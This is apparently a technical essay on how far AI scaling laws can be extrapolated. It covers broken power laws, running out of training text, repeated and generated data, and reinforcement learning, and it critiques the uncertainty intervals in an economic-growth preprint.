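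Kaplan and Chinchilla disagreed about the slope of a power law. The curve could also stop being a power law. It might have a break, a compute level beyond which the exponent takes a different value, or it might level off towards a ceiling. A power law with a smooth break at compute C_b has the form

P = k × C^β × [1 + (C / C_b)^(1/f)]^(−d × f)

The exponent is β far below C_b, where the bracket is close to one, and β − d far above it. The constant f controls how gradual the change is.

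Data inside the fitted range may not help test whether the exponent holds beyond it. For example, three different curves can all rise from 100 at 10^22 FLOP to 174 at 10^25. The first is a power law with an exponent of 0.08. The second has the same exponent up to 10^25, where it drops abruptly to 0.04. The third is a saturating curve that approaches a ceiling of 400.

| Compute (FLOP) | Power law | Broken law | Saturating curve |
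|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10^23 | 120 | 120 | 122 |
| 10^24 | 145 | 145 | 147 |
| 10^25 | 174 | 174 | 174 |
| 10^27 | 251 | 209 | 229 |
| 10^30 | 437 | 275 | 302 |

The power law and the broken law are identical inside the fitted range, but at 10^30 FLOP the power law predicts 58% more than the broken law. No statistical test can detect a break that lies beyond the data. The saturating curve differs from the other two by at most about 2% inside the range, and benchmark scores vary far too much between models to reveal a difference that small.

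A tight confidence interval does not show that the exponent holds beyond the fitted range, because the interval is valid only if the chosen formula is right. Gundlach and colleagues report exponents accurate to within 0.001, but from models with under 30 million parameters. Porian and colleagues provide an even clearer example, in which the flawed 2020 method still gave an R-squared of 0.999.

Different formulas fitted to the same runs can also extrapolate very differently. *Predictable Scale* (2025) introduces a formula, Farseer, in which the benefit of more data depends on model size. Farseer predicted six runs outside the fitted data, including a model with 25.1 billion parameters, with an average error of 0.50%, compared with 2.68% for the Chinchilla formula.

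*Skaling* (2026) later tested several formulas on the 112 runs from the same collection that used the most compute, after fitting each formula to the runs that used less. Its own formula had an average error of 0.60%, about a quarter of the Chinchilla formula's. The Chinchilla formula's error was highest, at 3.47%, near the best balance of model size and data. There, a simple power law fitted separately to each balance had the lowest error, at 0.77%. A forecaster who assumes that developers keep this balance may therefore not need a complicated formula. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) also reports that a model trained with eight times the fitted compute landed on the loss curve that Chen, Vegesna and colleagues had predicted.

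Krajewski and colleagues compared two formulas for benchmark scores, a power law for the logarithm of accuracy and a law with one break, and neither was clearly better. The average errors were 4.7% and 5.0% respectively, and each formula did better on six of the twelve benchmarks. The gap on individual benchmarks was often large. The broken law cut the error from 3.5% to 0.6% on a test of predicting missing words, but raised it from 9.7% to 13.9% on school mathematics. A break lets the curve follow the data more closely, including accidental bends that do not continue.

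Some tasks do not follow any smooth trend. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviews published results and finds predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. OpenAI reports that earlier models did worse as they grew larger on Hindsight Neglect, a task that asks whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out, but that GPT-4 did better. A curve fitted to the earlier models would have predicted a further decline.

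### What models above 10^25 FLOP show

Testing the exponent on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, such as GPT-4.5, Grok-3 and Grok 4, is difficult, first because developers no longer publish their training compute. OpenAI withheld the figure for GPT-4, citing competition and safety, and outside estimates for later models can differ widely.

Epoch AI's compute estimate for GPT-4.5 is about three times its estimate for GPT-4, so with β = 0.08, GPT-4.5 should perform 9% better. With the much higher estimate that Mertens and colleagues used, the expected improvement would be 52%. If the actual improvement were 20%, the exponent would be 0.16 using Epoch AI's estimate and 0.03 using the higher one.

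Training methods have also changed. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and the training program strengthens whatever produced the successful attempts. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it reported that the model solved 36.7% of a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 9.3% for the older GPT-4o. But o3-mini, a much cheaper model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, solved 87.3%. Pretraining on more text improved results on these problems, but reinforcement learning improved them more.

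Comparing Grok-3 with Grok 4 is also a poor test of the exponent. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used only about 9% more training compute, which at β = 0.08 would improve performance by less than 1%. Any larger improvement must have come from something else, and xAI greatly expanded reinforcement learning between the two models.

GPT-5 is an even clearer example, because its final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. The Epoch Capabilities Index places GPT-5 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model from 2024. At the slope Ho and colleagues estimated from the Llama models, producing that gap through compute alone would take 60 to 140 times as much compute. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would then have been trained with at most about 10^24 FLOP, a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which is hard to believe. Most of the gap must therefore come from better algorithms, reinforcement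 learning and longer reasoning. The same applies to any rise in the index through 2026, since newer models combine all of these with larger training runs.

Inference compute adds to the difficulty because it can substitute for training compute. Krajewski and colleagues measured how often a model solves a programming problem at least once in k attempts. The negative logarithm of this success rate falls as a power law in k, and it falls faster for models trained with more compute. So if developers increase training and inference compute together, a forecaster can't subtract a fixed amount for either effect.

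### How reinforcement learning scales

In 2023, OpenAI found that GPT-4 did about equally well on multiple-choice exams before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which came after its initial training and mainly taught it to follow instructions. Later reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers to hard problems, has a much larger effect on exam results.

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 processor hours to measure how success rates depend on reinforcement learning compute in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). Success rates followed an S-shaped curve as compute increased, and the researchers could predict the later part of a run of 100,000 processor hours from its earlier part. Some changes to the method raised the level at which performance flattened out, while others mainly affected how quickly the model reached that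 level.

An S-shaped curve has no constant exponent, so a forecaster who fits one to the steep part will overestimate later gains. The curve also describes further training of one existing model, so its ceiling may be higher for a better pretrained model. If so, the benefit of reinforcement learning depends partly on pretraining, and a forecaster cannot simply add the gains from the two.

The rapid growth of reinforcement learning can also distort β. Suppose a developer spends 1% as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, then raises it 100-fold while pretraining stays the same. Total compute only doubles, so if the model's score rises by 50%, the apparent exponent for total compute is 0.59. The developer cannot repeat this by doubling total compute again, because another 100-fold increase in reinforcement learning would raise total compute about 50-fold.

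*Automation Thresholds and Regime Transitions in AI-Driven Economic Growth* finds a higher exponent for models from 2024 and 2025, but its compute figures leave out reinforcement learning, which could help explain the difference.

### Continued scaling or weaker returns

The evidence from recent models can be read as continued scaling. The loss predictions for GPT-4 held over four orders of magnitude of compute, and GPT-4.5 did much better than GPT-4o without special training in reasoning. Whitfill and colleagues found a roughly constant exponent for task length in two model families. OpenAI also returned to larger training runs, and GPT-6 Astra reportedly used about 15 times as much compute as Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4.5. OpenAI presumably expected the larger run to be worth the cost, though it could have been wrong.

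Returns to pretraining may also be weakening. Mertens and colleagues found a lower slope among major developers' larger models, though overestimated compute may explain part of the difference. A falling exponent also fitted the task-length data slightly better than a constant one. OpenAI chose a smaller training run for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which suggests that more pretraining was not the best use of its compute at the time.

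That choice is weaker evidence of a break in the exponent than it appears. Epoch AI attributes it to OpenAI being able to gain more by scaling up reinforcement learning on a smaller model. Pretraining could keep its old exponent and still yield less improvement per unit of compute than a new method that had received little compute. The loss floor could also make the gains from larger models disappointing even if the exponent held.

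The available data are probably too noisy to choose between the two readings. Grok-3 used about 22 times as much compute as GPT-4, which should improve performance by 28% if β is still 0.08 and by 13% if it has dropped to 0.04. But algorithms also improved, and the 7.5-fold efficiency gain that Mertens and colleagues estimate would by itself raise performance by 17% at β = 0.08. Halving the exponent therefore has a smaller effect than algorithmic progress, even without counting reinforcement learning and inference.

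A developer could settle much of this question by publishing the compute and loss of its pretrained models, measured before any reinforcement learning, along with a prediction made in advance. Results from two such models, trained with 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, would directly test the exponent for loss. Benchmark results from the same models, with a fixed amount of inference compute, would show whether the exponent for scores also holds.

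## Allowing for data and algorithmic limits

A shortage of training text, unlike a shortage of electricity or chips, can lower the exponent itself, because developers with spare compute but no new text gain less from each additional operation. New algorithms can also change the exponent, usually upward.

### How much text a training run needs

A developer who uses about 20 tokens (D) for each parameter (N) has N = D / 20. Putting this into the formula C = 6 × N × D gives

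C = 0.3 × D², or D = √(C / 0.3)

The text needed therefore grows with the square root of compute. A hundred times more compute takes ten times more text.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Share of a stock of 300 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 0.29 trillion | 5.8 trillion | 2% |
| 10^27 | 2.9 trillion | 58 trillion | 19% |
| 10^29 | 29 trillion | 580 trillion | 190% |

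Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data* estimates the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. A training run of 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP would need all 300 trillion. If the stock is 100 trillion tokens, a run would need all of it at 3 × 10^27 FLOP, and if it is 1,000 trillion, at 3 × 10^29 FLOP. The lower compute figure is only about three times the compute reported for GPT-6 Astra.

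On a central path, where compute triples every year until 2030, text runs short in 2029. With fivefold growth a year, it would run short in 2028. *Automation Thresholds and Regime Transitions in AI-Driven Economic Growth* assumes that compute grows by 3% a year, and at that rate text would last for about 110 years. A data shortage therefore matters much more for realistic compute paths than for the preprint's own.

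The estimate uses a method that Villalobos, Ho and colleagues published in *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024). They start from about 250 billion web pages in Google's index, with about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they get a median of 510 trillion tokens. They judge that developers can use 10% to 40% of this text without much loss of quality, and that training on it repeatedly makes each usable token worth three to five tokens.

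The stock of 300 trillion tokens already counts repetition. If a fifth of the web text is good enough to train on, there are about 100 trillion unique tokens, and one pass through them is enough for a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. The central path reaches that level in 2027. After that, developers who rely on public text have to repeat it.

The date also depends on how much text developers use per parameter. At 41 tokens per parameter, the ratio Meta derived from its scaling laws for Llama 3, the stock of text runs short at 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP instead of 2.7 × 10^28. Images and video could add to the stock. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web's images are equivalent to 300 trillion tokens and its videos to 1,350 trillion, but nobody knows how much a model would learn about research from a token of video. The web is also growing, though Villalobos and colleagues allow for at most 10% a year.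 If compute grows fivefold a year, developers need 2.2 times as much text each year.

### Returns on compute after the text runs out

Developers who have no more text can still train larger models. In the Chinchilla formula, this shrinks the term for model size but leaves the data term unchanged. With the corrected constants, the best balance of model size and text uses 300 trillion tokens at 3.9 × 10^28 FLOP. Reducible loss is about 0.022 at that point, and nearly half of it comes from the data term.

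The next table shows what additional compute achieves from there. Its last column gives the compute multiple that would produce the same loss if text were unlimited.

| Compute, relative to where text runs out | Local exponent of reducible loss | Equivalent multiple with unlimited text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 6 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 34 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 56 |

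When developers run out of new training text, the exponent falls gradually because they had previously balanced model size against the amount of text. At the best balance, a little more compute helps equally whether it goes to a larger model or to more text, so putting it all into larger models is almost as effective at first. It becomes less effective as models grow too large for their data.

A forecaster can use the last column to correct a projection. In 2040, compute on the central path is about 120 times the level at which text runs out, but this increase has the same effect as an increase of about 20 times with unlimited text. If performance scales with this equivalent compute at β = 0.08, the text shortage lowers performance by 13% in 2040 and 33% in 2050. For comparison, lowering β from 0.08 to 0.06 with the anchor at 10^25 FLOP reduces performance at 2040 compute by 23%.

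These numbers come from a formula that researchers fitted to models trained with one pass through plentiful text. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant, 2026) identifies three faults in the formula outside those conditions. Its predicted loss goes to infinity as the dataset shrinks, although a model with no data can do no worse than an uninformed guess. It treats repeated examples as if they were new. It also cannot represent overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training text and gets worse at predicting other text. Bryant's alternative keeps loss between the floor and the level of an uninformed guess, and it extrapolated better on all five published sets of language-model runs in the comparison.

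### Training repeatedly on the same text

In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues proposed a formula for how much repeated text is worth. If U is the number of different tokens and r the number of additional passes through them, the effective amount of data is

D_eff = U × [1 + r* × (1 − e^(−r/r*))]

The constant r* determines how quickly repetition loses its value. The effective amount cannot exceed U × (1 + r*), however many passes a developer makes. According to Villalobos and colleagues, the 2023 experiments put the maximum gain at 3 to 15 times the original text. If the maximum is 15 times, four passes are worth 3.7 passes of new text, but 16 passes are worth only about 10.

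This formula allows repetition to become useless but never harmful. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters for up to 16 passes, and found that loss eventually rises. They add a penalty to the Chinchilla formula, which in its simplest version is

penalty = P × r × N / U

P is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with each pass and is larger for larger models and smaller datasets. In the more detailed version, each additional pass adds a larger penalty than the one before.

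Lovelace and colleagues tested the formulas by training the model each one recommends given 500 million different tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP. The ordinary Chinchilla formula recommends 700 million parameters and 10 passes over the data. Theirs recommends 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, and the resulting model's loss was 0.14 lower. They also found that much stronger weight decay, a training setting that keeps parameters small and discourages memorization, reduces the penalty by about 70%.

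*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) examines how good a model can get when text is fixed and compute is unlimited. It compares three training recipes on 200 million tokens. The standard recipe tunes the number of passes over the data, the learning rate and model size. The second also tunes weight decay, which for the largest models had to be about 30 times stronger than usual. The third also trains several models independently and averages their predictions (ensembling).

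| Recipe | Lowest loss | Data the standard recipe would need to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 1 times as much |
| Tuned weight decay | 3.43 | 2.3 times |
| Tuned weight decay and ensembling | 3.17 | 5.2 times |

The last two losses are extrapolated to infinitely large models, and the one in the last row is also extrapolated to infinitely many models. The best ensemble Kim and colleagues actually trained, with five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, was equivalent to having 3.75 times as much data. They suggest that ensembles help because each model happens to learn different features of the same text.

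In a repeat of the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens, the exponent for the effect of data on loss was between 0.23 and 0.24 for all three recipes. A better recipe therefore seems to multiply the value of text by a constant without changing the exponent. The compute that a stock of text can support grows with the square of its size, so if the multiplier of 5.2 held at the frontier, the text would last until compute reached 7 × 10^29 FLOP, about 27 times the limit without the better recipe. On the central path, that would postpone the shortage from 2029 to about 2035.

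That calculation is optimistic because the largest dataset in the experiment is almost 200,000 times smaller than the estimated stock, and the recipe reduces the text needed by using far more compute than usual. In a more practical test, Kim and colleagues further trained an existing three-billion-parameter model on mathematics. An ensemble of eight such models trained on 4 billion tokens scored 40.6% on average, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on 73 billion tokens with its original settings.

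The choice of training recipe can determine whether returns on compute are positive. With 100 million tokens and an older recipe that keeps weight decay fixed, loss falls to 3.35 at about 10^19 FLOP and then rises as compute increases. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) adjusted weight decay and the learning rate to each model and used ensembles. Their loss was 3.27 at 10^19 FLOP and below 3.20 at 10^20, 12 times the largest compute they used for fitting. Someone who had seen only the older results could have concluded that compute had stopped helping, when the training settings had caused the loss to rise.

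Baron and colleagues also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a second model becomes worthwhile at 14,000 × U^1.9 FLOP, where U is the number of tokens. That is about 2 × 10^19 FLOP for their 100 million tokens and would be about 6 × 10^30 FLOP for 100 trillion. The central path reaches that level of compute around 2040, but nobody has tested the rule anywhere near that scale.

### Generated text and reinforcement learning

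Developers can also train models on text that other models write. Kim and colleagues tested this by sampling text from an ensemble of eight models with 300 million parameters each, then training a single model of the same size on a mixture of real and generated text. The best model of that size trained on real text alone had a loss of 3.57. The ensemble had a loss of 3.32 and the new model 3.36, so the new model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage while using an eighth of the compute to run.

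More surprisingly, a single model also improved when it learned from text written by a model of its own size. Its loss matched the 3.43 predicted for an infinitely large model trained only on real text. Mixing in the original text was essential, since earlier studies had found that models can get worse when they learn from their own output.

These results suggest that developers can work around a shortage of human text. Reinforcement learning makes this more plausible, because developers can generate as many graded attempts at mathematics and programming problems as their compute allows. OpenAI's choice of a smaller pretraining run for GPT-5 suggests that reinforcement learning can already be a better use of compute than pretraining on more text.

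The objection to generated text and reinforcement learning is that neither supplies much new information about the world. The generated text in the experiment came from models trained on the same 200 million tokens, so it helped the new model use those tokens better. A correct or incorrect result in reinforcement learning carries at most one bit of information, even if the attempt was thousands of tokens long, whereas human text gives a model something to learn at every token. Many parts of research are also hard to check automatically. A program can verify a proof, but it cannot easily assess whether a research question was worth asking, and finding out whether a drug works takes years of trials.

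The evidence that generated text delays the data limit is stronger than the evidence that it removes the limit. Generated text has improved small models as much as a few times more data would, which would delay the limit by several years at recent growth rates. To show that the limit is gone, developers would have to keep the amount of human text fixed, increase compute by several orders of magnitude, and still find steady gains on tasks that no program can check.

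Even if reinforcement learning could replace training on text, the old exponent might not apply. An exponent estimated from pretraining describes how models learn from text, but success rates in reinforcement learning follow an S-shaped curve instead of a power law. A forecaster who expects this replacement needs a new estimate from models trained with reinforcement learning.

### Algorithms that multiply compute and algorithms that change the exponent

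Suppose reducible loss is k × C^(−p). A new algorithm that makes all compute go twice as far replaces C with 2C. On a log-log plot, the line moves down but keeps its slope. An algorithm that raises p makes the line steeper, so its advantage grows with compute. If p₁ is the old exponent and p₂ the new one, the advantage is proportional to

C^(p₂/p₁ − 1)

Gundlach and colleagues measured scaling exponents of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern Transformers, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a 2023 training budget, they estimate that an LSTM needs 3,360 times as much compute as the best combination of later methods. The switch to Transformers accounts for a factor of 352, the better balance of model size and data for 3.7, and all improvements that give the same advantage at every scale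 for 2.6. At 10^16 FLOP, the total factor could be only about 20.

The total is very sensitive to the difference between the two exponents. Gundlach and colleagues varied this difference by 25% in each direction, once with the anchor at 10^16 FLOP and once at a single FLOP.

| Gap between the exponents | Total gain, anchor at 10^16 FLOP | Total gain, anchor at 1 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 25% smaller | 485 | 17 |
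| As measured | 3,360 | 3,360 |
| 25% larger | 35,860 | 2.2 million |

A 25% change in the gap is only 0.0065. The statistical errors are smaller still, but Gundlach and colleagues expect larger errors from the training settings, the dataset and the assumed loss floor. The table shows how much of the apparent uncertainty can come from a bad anchor.

Their results complicate any forecast that adds algorithmic progress at a fixed yearly rate. A series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, which use only part of the model for each token, becomes 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs. The same models stay about twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so their yearly progress by that comparison is zero. The 63% comes entirely from rising compute, and if compute grew by 3% a year, the advantage over LSTMs would grow by only about 1% a year.

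A Transformer's exponent also already includes this gain, so a forecaster who estimates β from current models and then adds progress measured against LSTMs counts the gain twice. Measuring progress against the best current algorithm avoids this, but such estimates are much less common.

Chen and colleagues found a more recent way to change the exponent. They begin training with a relatively shallow model and later make it deeper by copying some of its layers. This worked best between half and four-fifths of the way through training. They fitted scaling laws for this method and for a standard Transformer to runs between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP, tuning each method separately.

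At 10^20 FLOP, the standard model needed 1.6 times as much compute as the growing model to reach the same loss. A test run of a 7.4-billion-parameter model at eight times the fitted compute confirmed the growing model's curve, but the 1.8-fold advantage there also depends on an extrapolated curve for the standard model. At 10^25 FLOP, the fitted laws give a 2.7-fold advantage.

If the advantage grows from 1.6 to 2.7 over five orders of magnitude of compute, the new exponent is about 5% higher than the old one. That would raise a β of 0.08 to about 0.084, which is well inside the preprint's range of 0.06 to 0.10. The full advantage of 2.7 would raise performance at 10^25 FLOP by 8%. A real improvement in the exponent can therefore make little difference for decades.

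Other changes in the same experiments affected only the constant. In models that did not grow, giving repeated layers their own parameters saved 6% to 8% of compute at every scale, and making the standard model deeper saved a similar amount. Poor tuning can hide an improvement in the exponent. When Chen and colleagues trained one of their modified designs with the standard model's settings, its better exponent disappeared.

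### Repeated efficiency doublings

*Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) treats the C in a scaling law as "logical compute", the work that a simple, full-precision version of the model would do. Better chips, lower-precision arithmetic and more efficient software all deliver the same logical compute with less energy. In this view, they make it practical to keep moving along the scaling law without changing the law itself.

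To see why Lu thinks such gains are necessary, suppose developers have the same energy budget every year and efficiency doubles d times a year. After t years, the share of today's reducible loss that remains is

X = [1 + (2^(d × t) − 1) / (d × ln 2)]^(−p)

The table shows how long reducible loss takes to halve with the exponent of 0.063 in Lu's example and with the exponent of 0.154 from the original Chinchilla formula.

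| Efficiency | Years at p = 0.063 | Years at p = 0.154 |
|---|---|---|
| Never improves | 60,000 | 90 |
| Doubles every two years | 29 | 10 |
| Doubles every 16 months | 20 | 7 |

The argument shows why steady progress requires exponentially growing compute under a power law with a small exponent. It is weaker as a claim about what developers must do. The formula adds up the compute of all years as if a single model could use it all, so the first row describes a training run that never ends. Energy and spending have also not been constant, and while budgets grow, progress can continue without gains in efficiency.

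The paper presents no new measurements, and past rates of improvement vary too much to determine d. Lu cites a 16-month doubling for image recognition and a 280-fold fall over two years in the price of a given level of language-model performance, or about four doublings a year. Lu warns against comparing the two directly. In a growth projection, gains in chip efficiency belong in the compute path and gains in algorithms belong in effective compute. If the projection already includes these gains, adding Lu's doublings would count them twice.

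Lu's view that efficiency gains leave the scaling law unchanged also conflicts with the evidence on LSTMs and growing models. It fits many improvements, including most of those Gundlach and colleagues tested, but not the largest one.

### What algorithmic saturation would look like

If algorithms stopped improving, models from successive years would fall on the same curve of performance against compute, so the compute needed to reach a fixed score would stop falling. An exponent estimated across several years would drop, because it would no longer include gains from better algorithms.

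Measured gains in algorithmic efficiency also depend on which older algorithm is used for comparison. Efficiency measured against LSTMs would seem to keep rising as long as developers trained larger Transformers, even if nobody had a new idea. A test for saturation should therefore compare each year's method with the previous year's at several levels of compute. It should also keep reinforcement learning and inference compute fixed, because changes in either could hide a slowdown in pretraining.

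Algorithmic progress shows no clear sign of saturation yet. Mertens and colleagues found large efficiency gains up to late 2024, and the growing models and better recipes for repeated text both date from 2026. But progress has been uneven, and the later changes to the Transformer that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave only modest constant gains. Chen and colleagues write that better data, not better architecture, has been the main source of pretraining gains for many years. If that is right, a shortage of good text could slow algorithmic progress as well.

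### When theory predicts that the exponent should change

Researchers do not agree on why performance follows a power law. According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), the leading hypothesis is that exponents reflect both the statistical structure of the data and the learning algorithm. The paper adds that exponents may not be universal, and that the power-law form could result from fitting too restricted a formula.

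A simple example shows how data could produce a power law. Suppose a dataset contains many separate patterns, and the nth most common has a frequency proportional to n^(−1.35). If a model learns the most common patterns first, then after it has learned n of them, the rest make up a share of the text proportional to n^(−0.35). Learning ten times as many patterns removes about 55% of the remaining errors, however many the model has already learned. If n grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the exponent for model size is 0.35, close to the value in the Chinchilla formula.

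In this example, the exponent stays constant as long as the rare patterns keep the same distribution. It would change if developers switched to data with a different distribution, such as code or video, or if the model had learned nearly every pattern in the data. Text generated by a model would contain few of the patterns the model had not learned, which fits the finding that generated text works best when mixed with real text.

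Some evidence supports this explanation. Kim and colleagues found almost the same data exponent for three very different recipes. Gundlach and colleagues' compute exponent of 0.093 is also close to those Porian and colleagues found with similar text and the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). Hoffmann and colleagues, who used different text and a different tokenizer, found 0.154.

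But data cannot be the whole explanation, because LSTMs and Transformers trained on the same text had different exponents. Chen and colleagues suggest that an architecture changes the exponent when it removes a kind of waste that grows with scale. They think that as standard Transformers get deeper, a growing share of their layers contributes little. When they scaled only the width of their models, one change that had improved the exponent gave only a constant gain, as this explanation predicts.

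Both explanations suggest that buying more chips alone should not change the exponent. It is more likely to change when developers switch to a different kind of training data or a substantially different architecture. The estimates of text supply imply that frontier developers will have to change their training data before 2030, so an exponent fitted to models trained mostly on new human text deserves less confidence from then on.

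## Reporting the projection with its uncertainty

The range around a projection should show readers how much the result depends on the choices behind it. The worked example projects AI research efficiency from 10^25 to 10^30 FLOP, which the largest training runs would reach around 2036 on the central compute path. It keeps the assumption in *Automation Thresholds and Regime Transitions in AI-Driven Economic Growth* that research efficiency rises in proportion to test scores, although the scores would reach their ceiling before 10^30 FLOP.

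### Carrying the standard error forward

With performance fixed at an anchor of 10^25 FLOP, efficiency grows by a multiple of (C / 10^25)^β. The logarithm of that multiple is β × ln(C / 10^25), so

standard error of ln(multiple) = standard error of β × ln(C / 10^25)

The preprint's full-sample estimate of β is 0.064, with a standard error of 0.021. Extrapolating five orders of magnitude beyond 10^25 FLOP gives a central multiple of 10^(5 × 0.064), or 2.1. At that point ln(C / 10^25) is 11.5, so the standard error of the multiple's natural log is 11.5 × 0.021, or 0.24. Moving 1.96 standard errors in either direction divides or multiplies the central multiple by 1.6, so the 95% interval runs from 1.3 to 3.4. Putting the ends of the exponent's 95% interval, 0.023 and 0.105, into the power law gives the same range.

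| Compute (FLOP) | Orders of magnitude beyond the anchor | Multiple | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.1 to 1.6 |
| 10^30 | 5 | 2.1 | 1.3 to 3.4 |
| 10^35 | 10 | 4.4 | 1.7 to 11 |

These intervals are for the average score at each level of compute, and individual models vary much more. In the full sample, the standard deviation of scores is about 42% of the average, and compute explains little of that variation. If models at 10^30 FLOP scattered around the line by the same proportion, the 95% interval for a single new model would run from about 0.8 to 5.3.

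*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern in data from two public leaderboards. Nearly all of its 95% prediction intervals contained the observed benchmark scores. The width of the intervals came mainly from variation in the scores, and error in the fitted curve added little. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was one of two benchmarks with wide intervals, and the preprint's average includes a subset of its questions.

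A growth model uses the average efficiency of all AI systems at work, so the narrower interval is the appropriate input. The wider interval is appropriate for checking the projection against a single new AI model.

### The interval assumes that the formula is right

The calculation above assumes that the trend stays a straight line on log-log axes up to 10^30 FLOP, and allows only for error in its slope. More data would make this problem worse, because the interval would narrow without accounting any better for a break in the trend beyond the data. With ten times as many models, the standard error would fall to about 0.007 and the interval would shrink to between 1.8 and 2.4.

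Bootstrap intervals have the same weakness, as Bryant points out, because every refit shares the same error if the formula is wrong. Bryant recommends conformal prediction, which measures how wrong the formula has been in practice:

1. Sort the training runs by compute and fit the formula to the lowest 40%.
2. Predict the remaining runs and record the errors.
3. Move the cut up by 5% of the runs and repeat, stopping once the cut passes 85%.
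4. Put an interval around the new prediction wide enough to have covered 90% of the recorded errors.

If the formula has tended to predict too much improvement, the interval shifts to correct for it. The method assumes that errors in the new prediction will resemble those in the tests, which is reasonable only if the new prediction extrapolates about as far as the tests did. The compute figures in the preprint's summary table span 4.5 orders of magnitude, so no split of them into fitting and test data can test an extrapolation over five orders of magnitude.

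### A break at 10^27 FLOP

Suppose the exponent is 0.08, the preprint's baseline, up to 10^27 FLOP and then changes. The multiple at 10^30 is

10^(2 × exponent before the break + 3 × exponent after it)

The next table includes a case where the exponent rises. Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent about 39% higher for Transformers than for the older LSTMs, and a similar gain from a future architecture would raise the exponent from 0.08 to about 0.11.

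| Exponent up to 10^27 | Exponent beyond 10^27 | Multiple at 10^30 | Constant exponent with the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.08 | 2.5 | 0.080 |
| 0.08 | 0.04 | 1.9 | 0.056 |
| 0.08 | 0 | 1.45 | 0.032 |
| 0.08 | 0.11 | 3.1 | 0.098 |
| 0.06 | 0.06 | 2.0 | 0.060 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 3.2 | 0.100 |

The last two rows are the ends of the preprint's scenario range, which runs from 2.0 to 3.2. The preprint claims that this range "mitigates" the risk of extrapolation, though it adds that some uncertainty will remain. The range includes the case in which returns strengthen but excludes both cases in which they weaken, so it doesn't protect against the weaker scaling that the preprint itself warns about.

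When the exponent halves, the multiple is 1.9, just below the range's lower limit of 2.0. The size of this gap depends on where the example stops. The multiple stays within the range up to 10^29 FLOP, then falls further below it with each order of magnitude.

The gap is also much clearer in growth rates than in the level of performance at 10^30 FLOP, where a forecaster could easily overlook it. With the preprint's λ and φ, and compute growing 1.5-fold a year, the bracket implies that better AI efficiency adds between 2.4 and 4.1 percentage points to steady-state growth. A halved exponent adds 1.6 points, and an exponent of zero adds nothing.

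The regression's interval of 1.3 to 3.4 contains both weaker cases, but only because the data are noisy. A larger sample would narrow the interval and exclude them. Even so, the preprint would have covered more of the risk by using its own 95% interval than by choosing a bracket with a lower end of 0.06.

### What the preprint's Monte Carlo interval covers

A Monte Carlo simulation draws random values for uncertain parameters, runs the model for each draw and reports the spread of the results. Using 500 draws, the preprint projects median productivity growth of 4.2% in 2050, with a 95% interval of 3.5% to 5.4%. It attributes the width of its intervals to "genuine uncertainty about scaling parameters".

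But the table that supplies the draws doesn't include β, λ or φ. It has only four parameters: AI's baseline efficiency, the critical size of AI capital, the efficiency with which investment becomes AI capital, and the rate at which AI capital wears out.

The preprint calculates the standard errors of the four parameters by adding random noise of 10% to each calibration target, recalibrating the model and recording how much the parameters move. The 10% is an assumption, so these standard errors do not come from data either. Assuming 20% would roughly double them. At least one target, the date at which AI capital reaches its critical size, is itself a projection.

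Depreciation has a central value of 0.02 and a standard error of 0.01, so about 11 of the 500 normal draws should be negative. A negative depreciation rate would mean that AI capital grows without investment. The preprint does not mention excluding such draws, which suggests that nobody checked the output closely.

The projected gain in GDP by 2050 is also suspicious because the Monte Carlo and scenario tables give the same low, middle and high values (78%, 120% and 191%), although the two exercises use different inputs and give different ranges for productivity growth. The Monte Carlo interval for the stock of ideas implies gains of roughly 90% to 172% over an economy growing by 1% a year. The GDP interval in the Monte Carlo table may therefore have come from the scenarios.

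On the preprint's slow compute path, adding β to the draws would hardly change the 2050 results, because its full 95% interval would shift research efficiency by only about 10%, even with the anchor at today's compute. On the central compute path, the same interval changes efficiency by a factor of about 2.8.

The interval of 3.5% to 5.4% therefore shows only how much projected growth would vary if the model were correct, β, λ and φ were known exactly, and the calibration targets were accurate to about 10%. It does not account for a wrong exponent, a break, a different compute path or research that needs human input at some steps. The preprint rightly calls the interval conditional on the model's structure, but it then describes the acceleration as "robust", which these draws cannot establish.

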